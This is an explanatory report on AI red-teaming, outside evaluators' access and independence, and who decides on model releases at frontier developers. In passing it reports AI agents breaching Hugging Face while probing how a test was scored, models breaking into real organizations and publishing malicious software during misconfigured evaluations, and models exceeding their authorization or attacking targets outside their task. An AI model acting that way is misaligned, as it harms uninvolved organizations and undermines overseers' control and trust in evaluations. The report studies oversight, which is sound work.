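A low failure rate in a random sample of prompts puts no limit on what a determined attacker can achieve, because attackers look for the rare prompt that works, learn from each refusal, and can reuse or share what they find. If one prompt in ten million always made a model fail, a random test of 10,000 prompts would miss it 99.9% of the time, but anyone who found it could make the model fail at will. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long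 enough prompt will elicit it.

Crucible shows the effect of repetition. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, yet users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they took on. At a constant 1.97% success rate, someone who learned nothing along the way would still have an even chance of succeeding within about 35 attempts. Fourteen people solved the hardest challenge, where the success rate was 0.03% per attempt, the same as the bound from 10,000 clean trials.

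Measuring how much effort an attack takes is more informative. OpenAI's framework suggests measuring red-teamers' success against the resources they used, and Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim of security as making an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. Learning that a skilled team with full access found nothing in six weeks is more useful than learning that 10,000 prompts produced no failures, provided the team resembles the attackers the developer is worried about.

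### The dispute over red-teaming

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that the word "red-teaming" covers practices with little in common. Among their six cases, which included GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, some organizations tested once and others used early findings to plan further rounds. Most looked for harmful behavior in general, though one concentrated on national security. No common standard specified what they had to report. Only half published examples of what had gone wrong, and only one of those released all of its attacks, 38,961 in total.

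Every exercise exposed problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The researchers concluded that presenting red-teaming as a solution to every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them.

The fact that no release was blocked is weak evidence for that conclusion by itself, because a developer may find a fault, repair it and then reasonably release the model. The missing reports on repairs are stronger evidence, because without them outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had dealt with what the testers found. The survey also contains evidence in favor of red-teaming, which in all six cases revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

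The companies' own red-teamers accept part of the criticism. Ahmad and colleagues write that red-teaming is no panacea, and that it needs externally set thresholds and a way to hold developers accountable for the risks it uncovers. Bullwinkel and colleagues defend it as a way to discover new harms. Benchmarks let people compare models on known harms, while red-teamers can find new ones and help build the next benchmark. On this view, red-teaming can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it is safe. This answers the criticism that red-teaming is theater only if developers and governments stop treating the exercise itself as a sign of safety.

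Most attempts to standardize red-teaming have been guidance. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and required the standards agency NIST to write guidelines. Even companies experienced in red-teaming asked NIST for more concrete advice. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to methods in September 2024, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) lists others from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer Microsoft's threat-model format as a step toward a common way of describing findings, but warn that any single framework may be too restrictive.

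In 2024 Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions to answer before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. They wanted reports to cover, at a minimum, the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the developer did about the findings, and what other evaluations it carried out. In 2026 Feffer and colleagues said reports should also include the instructions, because results are hard to interpret without them. They reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods and found that disclosure still varied widely. Some researchers published their full instructions, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and others mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions.

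Publishing a successful attack can help someone misuse the model, so there is good reason to keep it private, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness. Publishing the number of testers, their hours, the version they attacked or the cost of the exercise carries little of that risk, and readers need these details to judge how much confidence to place in a test that found no weaknesses.

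## Independent evaluators: access, independence and publication

Developers usually set the terms for outside evaluators, so they can keep the details of a red-teaming exercise private. Before an evaluation starts, the developer and the evaluator agree on how long it will last and what the evaluator may see and publish. Readers need to know these terms to judge the result.

METR ran its first pilot tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. No one formally expected the results to affect whether the models were deployed. METR later asked people not to call these pilots audits, partly because it lacked the access a proper evaluation needs.

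### What each kind of access can show

With query access, an evaluator sends prompts to the model and reads the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is too little for a rigorous audit. An evaluator who sees only answers can't easily tell why a model failed or whether the failure is part of a wider pattern. With the weights, the evaluator can calculate which inputs are most likely to cause a failure, fine-tune the model to see whether it has a suppressed ability, and examine its internal activity. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, code and the developer's own test results to help them decide where to look.

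| What the evaluator receives | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished product | How the model and its safeguards respond to the prompts tried | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | Abilities that refusals and filters would hide | Whether the product's safeguards work |
| Reasoning traces | Signs that the model recognized a test or planned to mislead | Anything the model does not write out |
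| Weights and internal activity | Rare failures and suppressed abilities | How the developer trained the model and uses it |
| Training records and internal documents | Whether training rewarded bad behavior, and how staff monitor the model | Anything that staff did not record or hand over |
| Conversations with staff | Doubts, informal practices and gaps in the documents | Whether the accounts are accurate |

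Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), points out that until recently outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, the developer's staff may have been using the model for months, so the test comes too late to prevent any harm from that use. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as monitoring everywhere the company runs it, and an evaluator can't check those controls by sending prompts.

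Apollo's main example is the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened well before outsiders would have tested a final version. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument, but the order of events supports it.

Developers object that deep access could expose their secrets, and attackers do target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Casper and colleagues suggest that evaluators could work in a secure room at the company, or use an interface that lets them run calculations on the weights without copying them.

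*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they can provide. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The outside evaluations of 2026 fell well short of the highest level because developers still decided which records and systems were off limits.

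### Who chooses the evaluator and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts see this as a problem for independence. An evaluator who publishes harsh findings may not get access to the next model, whether or not the developer paid for the work.

METR, for example, avoids the more obvious conflict of interest. According to its *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its assessments, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and tokens for this work. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, so it can work without developers' fees, but it still depends on developers agreeing to give it access to their models.

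Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator, which raised a clear conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

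Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria for evaluators, including expertise in testing frontier models and independence, which rules out holding equity in the company under review. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it could still lose a valuable partnership if it wrote a critical report.

The state pays for a government institute's work, so the institute does not need the developer's money. It still needs the developer to hand over the model early enough to test it properly.

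### Tests before release: Astra and GPT-5

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and published its report on 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. On release day, outsiders could rely only on OpenAI's system card. The institute found that in simulations Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its task, which was relevant to customers who planned to give the model access to their systems. A report published after release can still influence later restrictions, but the public can't use it to judge the release decision at the time.

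Public funding protected the institute from one kind of pressure, but it still did not have time for every test it had planned.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 relied partly on answers from OpenAI. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025), METR estimated that the model could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by speeding up AI research, copying itself beyond human control or sabotaging an AI company.

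METR could read the model's reasoning traces, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions that are hard to settle by testing, such as whether training might have taught the model to disguise its reasoning. The answers made the evaluation more informative than querying the model alone would have. But METR had to take much of this information on trust, so its conclusion depended on the accuracy of OpenAI's answers. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

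### Reviews of a developer's own risk report

In a review of a risk report, the outside evaluator judges the developer's argument and might not run new tests on the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published in October, was a pilot of this kind. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 the following March.

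METR (2026) was more critical in its May review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6.

METR found that the survey showed little about the risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR thought the argument did not account for the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research before automating it completely.

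METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but its main criticism was that Anthropic's report did not establish that conclusion. METR relied instead on evidence that had appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, and METR published both its original review and an updated one covering the expected changes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

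For the reports it published on 5 November, METR had much deeper access than Apollo, which had been given three days to test Astra. Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic supplied internal data and METR interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The analysis included models that Anthropic had not released.

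METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also found that the public version of the August risk report understated, overall, how much the company's progress was accelerating.

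Outsiders can't fully check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose the redactions, and explain which conclusions relied on the redacted evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

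Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out its safety policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive. The safety argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell which redactions it explains and which mainly protect Anthropic's business.

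Much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were uncertain about it. Other experts might therefore have interpreted it differently from METR, but outsiders cannot check. The right to describe redactions at least lets the evaluator tell readers that some evidence was withheld.

#### When Anthropic must seek a review

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must complete a full external review when a risk report meets both of these conditions:

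- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
- It is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make this judgment.

The Trust is a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of the company's directors. In version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an external review and to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects. It also gave the Trust a right to regular briefings. A review the Trust requests may be private, so the public may not see the result.

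The policy also bars the reviewing organization and the people doing the review from having a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors may not have close personal relationships with its staff. Reviewers receive a version from which Anthropic has removed only what it must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They assess the company's reasoning and its redactions, and may publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review.

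Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the Board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report by then. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the Board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later. For now, outside review is better suited to exposing weak arguments than to preventing decisions based on them.

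The first condition is now disputed. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes a comment from Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the November findings as showing that progress at Anthropic had already sped up enough to cross the threshold. If she is right, a redacted report on the models concerned would need a full review.

A full review would have to cover every section of the report, although reviewers could divide the work. METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research, and SecureBio took on the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. But CNA reports that SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so its current terms would not meet the policy's standard for a compulsory review.

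### Investigations after incidents, and tests that caused them

Outsiders can also investigate after something goes wrong. In July 2026, METR published a guide to the questions an investigation of an AI agent's misconduct should answer and the access it might need. According to Tom's Guide, METR's approach involves reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behavior.

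METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, reported on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This made it less certain that the breach was an attempt to cheat, as it was commonly described. Testing the finished model probably would not have settled the question.

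Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organizations during evaluations dating back to April. The models were supposed to be working in sealed environments, but the evaluations were misconfigured and the models could reach the open internet. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems.

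Irregular, the security lab that also tested Astra, ran some of these evaluations as a contractor. Whoever ran an evaluation had to make sure its environment was sealed. Anthropic was responsible for the models and, as the client, could have insisted on proof that the environment was sealed before testing began. Hiring a contractor therefore did not relieve Anthropic of responsibility for the breaches. The affected organizations had no part in either company's decisions.

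Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and METR began investigating the incidents. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The halt reduced the danger to outsiders, but while it lasted, it also limited what they could learn about the cyber abilities of Anthropic's models.

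A realistic test of those abilities needs a capable model with working tools, so evaluators must contain the model as carefully as its developer does. The reviewer criteria in Anthropic's policy cover expertise, candor and conflicts of interest, but they don't require reviewers to show that they can run a dangerous test safely, probably because the policy is about reviewing reports.

### Embedded evaluators

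An embedded evaluator works inside the developer's offices and systems for weeks or months. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Both companies agreed to outside assessments in a White House accord they signed later that month.

The companies then had to negotiate the details. Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would leak. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA, Anthropic was developing three tiers:

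- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier.
- Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
- Those in the third have employee-like access and similar publication rights. METR is in this tier.

OpenAI announced its own program a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each received a different task. Apollo published its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares three of the arrangements.

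| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Code, data, training runs and intermediate checkpoints, for agreed models, periods and claims | A handful of models, their reasoning traces, selected tests and safety case documents |
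| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrowly defined redactions | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI may request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI decides whom to authorize.

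Apollo can't publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this rule from Apollo's announcement. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects readers from rumor, but it also gives OpenAI considerable control over evidence known only to its staff.

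METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR sets its own priorities within that run and looks for misbehavior that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire's researchers will instead analyze the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

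The terms are narrower than Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots.

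Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, accused the company of quietly walking back its promise. He knew this kind of work well because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, but he may have had a grievance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

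The restriction on publishing findings about internal-only models seems more serious than the lack of access to Slack. Evaluators sought to work inside the companies largely because harm can occur before a model is released. Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but the public will not learn any of the results. Anthropic made redactions but let METR publish findings about unreleased models.

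Transluce will give its full findings, including those readers can't see, to the OpenAI Foundation Board's Safety and Security Committee, which has authority over the company. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff it sends. The two organizations plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its terms.

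In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes a post in which Amodei argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, because a single company that ignored the standards could put the public at risk.

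## Who decides whether a model is released

At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives decide whether to release a model. Outside evaluators can criticize the model but cannot stop its release. Both companies publish rules on who advises the executives and who can intervene. The rules differ most in what happens when an adviser and the chief executive disagree.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI describes how it decides whether to release a model in Appendix B of its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group reads the reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. It then sends a recommendation, with its reasons, to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates. That person decides whether to deploy the model and accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf. The board of directors may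 reverse the decision or order a different course.

The group approves the threat models behind the capability thresholds, decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model, and can ask for more testing. None of these powers lets it block a release. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI says the group does not have the ability to "filibuster", so it can't stop a launch by withholding its advice.

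Leadership also appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. The executives who wanted to launch therefore decide whether to reappoint a member who keeps recommending delays. Nothing in the appendix protects that member, though this doesn't prove that members soften their advice.

OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning internally, which makes it harder for executives to ignore a warning without anyone noticing. For major releases, it also publishes its own reasons for deploying, with redactions where it considers them necessary. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so an outsider could read the company's reasons without learning that its advisers had objected.

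Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk. This is sensible for a company that releases models often, but it favors attaching conditions to a launch over refusing it.

The person in leadership who weighs the group's advice also has to provide the staff and computing power for safeguards, which can be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

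The specialists who prepare the evidence work under the same management. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team the month before and moved senior members to other teams. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). On either account, the specialists report to company managers, not the board.

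### The board's Safety and Security Committee

The board exercises oversight mainly through its Safety and Security Committee, which can review decisions and demand reports from leadership. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. In November 2025 the committee had four members, all OpenAI directors, including Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command. Altman left the committee in 2024.

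The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept formal control. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* describes the conditions on which the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to the change. Safety and security decisions must come before financial considerations, and Kolter, who sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, may attend all of the company's board meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions.

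Under the agreements, the committee can require mitigations, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Kolter described the power more modestly, saying the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The difference between requiring and requesting would matter if an executive refused. He also said the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had.

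The committee considers a wider range of harms than the Preparedness Framework does. The framework covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kolter said his committee looks at the whole range of safety and security issues, and it may be able to halt the release of a chatbot so badly designed that it damages people's mental health.

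Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the committee has used this authority. Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Appendix B does not require leadership to wait for the committee before launching a model. To learn of a problem in time, the committee depends largely on reports from the people it oversees.

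For the European Union, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adds oversight of systemic risk by the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the models there. The framework refers readers back to Appendix B for details of who approves a deployment.

### Whether the 2026 rewrite changed the chain

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so Appendix B may change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports plans for stronger monitoring, earlier safeguards during development and more computing power for studying how models reason. It mentions no change to who makes decisions.

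The April 2025 version of the framework still seemed to be in force on 1 September, when OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and linked to that version's announcement. In that version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it appears to have made its first Critical rating before finishing the update.

At the end of September, OpenAI was also working on a framework for safety documentation during training. It appears not to have published a full replacement for the 2025 rules by mid-November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's November account of its practices, still gave the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee a role. But it said the advisory group may conduct a review, whereas Appendix B has the group review every deployment the framework covers. If the new framework adopts the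 looser wording, the group will have less influence than it formally has now.

### Anthropic's two approvals

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans for deployment or further development may go ahead.

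The officer is a staff member who carries out the policy, interprets it where it is unclear, and approves relevant development and deployment decisions. The policy's wording supports the reading that the officer and the chief executive must both agree, which would give the officer a veto in practice, but it includes no procedure for a disagreement between them. It also doesn't specify who appoints the officer or what protects the officer from dismissal. Anthropic has given the post to co-founders, who have the standing to oppose the chief executive but also close ties to the business.

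The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism after the two executives have given their approval. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with each release, so directors and trustees can understand the company's overall risk without having considered a particular launch beforehand. At least 200 employees receive the full report, so the executives would find it hard to hide a weak argument.

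When a decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparisons with rivals, the procedure changes, and the Board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic might argue, for instance, that its model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. This requirement is the clearest veto in the policy, and it covers an argument that a company competing with rivals will often be tempted to make.

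OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, which outsiders could at least check, and stay more protective than the rival. Leadership can make the change without separate approval from the board.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
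|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, through a draft risk report |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a person he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the Board and the Trust if comparisons with rivals play a major role |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board, while its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The policy names no one, although the Board and the Trust learn of each decision on a risk report |
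| Who appoints them | Leadership appoints the advisory group, and directors make up the committee | The policy does not specify who appoints the officer, and the Trust elects some directors |
| Who changes the rules | Leadership, after a recommendation from the advisory group | The Board, in consultation with the Trust |

The last row matters because whoever can change the rules can also change the arrangements in the rows above. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose changes, but they need the Board's approval. At OpenAI, leadership decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework, as it does on releases, unless the board steps in.

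### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The frameworks that four other developers published in 2025 also leave the release decision inside the company. At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body has to find the safety case adequate before a model that has reached a critical capability level becomes generally available. The February 2025 version of its framework named several internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that could review the company's response to a dangerous capability.

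Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more testing or require further mitigations. At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for the AI governance program, or their delegates, made the final decision based on a written recommendation. At both companies, as at OpenAI, staff prepare the case and senior managers decide.

xAI's framework relied on "risk owners", each responsible for an area such as cyberattacks or loss of control. This gives someone a clear duty to reduce a particular danger, but it isn't the same as having the last word on a release.

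### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows how little outsiders learn about how such decisions are made. Saachi Jain announced that the model had fallen short on respecting its authorization and reporting to users. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models, but OpenAI seems not to have made it reliably respect the limits of a task.

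These results concerned the model's behavior rather than a new dangerous capability, but the Preparedness Framework allows for such evidence. OpenAI can argue that a highly capable model is safe by showing that it consistently follows instructions, and that argument is weaker if the model exceeds its authorization. The framework lists lying to a user as an example of evidence against that argument. OpenAI could therefore have rejected GPT-6.1 under the framework, but it could equally have done so for ordinary reasons of product quality. Jain's statement is consistent with both explanations and included no scores or pass marks.

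OpenAI also did not name the person who decided. Under Appendix B, it should have been Altman or someone he had designated. Jain may have been that designee or only the spokesperson. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers. Neither report mentions a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group or any action by the board's committee.

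The decision is still good evidence that people inside OpenAI can stop a launch at some commercial cost. It is weaker evidence about the formal checks, because there is no sign that anyone overruled the chief executive. The circumstances also favored caution. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after its agents accessed government websites without authorization, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

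Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who now runs a research center at Georgetown University, approved of the delay. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she said that there is no settled science yet for developing AI safely, so all the companies are improvising. She doubted that companies with a competitor close behind would weigh the risks as the public would want.

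### The test of GPT-4 in India

In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. In June 2024 The New York Times reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had been told that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine with an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. He added that once the board learned of the tests, it did nothing to stop a wider release.

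Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. The company later acknowledged that some of them had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. The admission doesn't show whether anyone deliberately avoided the review or simply thought that a small test didn't need one.

The joint board's powers made no difference in India because nobody asked the board to use them. A body with a full veto could be bypassed in the same way. Developers need a technical or contractual barrier that keeps a model from users until the reviewers approve it, especially when a partner company runs its own copy.

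Neither company had published a safety framework at the time. OpenAI's current framework would cover a frontier model before any external deployment, but Appendix B has no rule about partners. Anthropic's policy comes closer to addressing the problem because the Responsible Scaling Officer must review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. That review can ensure that a contract requires the partner to wait for approval, but the developer still has to find out if the partner deploys the model without it.

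### Advice or a veto

There is a reasonable case for leaving the final decision to one executive. Release decisions combine technical evidence with judgments about benefits, customers and rivals' conduct, and a single decision-maker can't shift responsibility to a committee. Advisers may also report risks more frankly if they aren't responsible for the commercial result. One person can act faster in an emergency, and OpenAI has a fast-track procedure in which the group's chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership.

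The objection is that the chief executive may have the most to gain from releasing the model. In that case, an adviser can do little except put a warning on record. The record is a stronger deterrent if someone independent reads it, so the board's access to the group's reasoning matters more than the group's formal independence. OpenAI could also disclose each time its leadership overrules the group, even if it withholds the technical details.

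A body with a veto can block a release without persuading the executive. But it can still make mistakes, and wrongly blocking a release can also do harm, for instance when the new model would have replaced a less safe one. Directors usually work part-time and know much less about a model than the staff who built it. If they see the evidence only a day before launch, they may approve whatever management recommends.

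Using formal power against a determined chief executive is also difficult. OpenAI's board, which then included Toner, dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. Directors may find it easier to delay one model for a month, because that does not threaten the whole company as removing a chief executive does. The board's powers may therefore be more useful than some people concluded from Altman's return. The attorneys general could also object if OpenAI ignored a halt that its agreements with them allow.

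On paper, OpenAI has the stronger check at board level and Anthropic has the stronger one inside management. Anthropic's officer can probably refuse approval before a launch but has no published protection from dismissal. OpenAI's committee is more independent of the chief executive, but it may hear of a problem late. A developer could combine the two by having an officer who answers to the board and can delay a release until the directors have considered it.

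### Schuett's proposal for internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposes internal auditors as a different kind of check in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). These employees examine whether a company's risk management works. They are independent of senior management and report to the board, usually through its audit committee. Banks and other large companies already use them alongside the managers who run each business and the specialists who oversee its risks.

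Auditors at an AI developer might check whether every model in use had gone through the required review, whether the advisory group had received all the unfavorable results, and whether staff had put the promised safeguards in place. They would not decide on individual releases. Such an audit might have uncovered the Indian test, though probably only after it had begun. Schuett also argues that auditors would offer employees somewhere to take concerns and give directors a more accurate picture of the risk. Directors who depend on management for information would benefit most.

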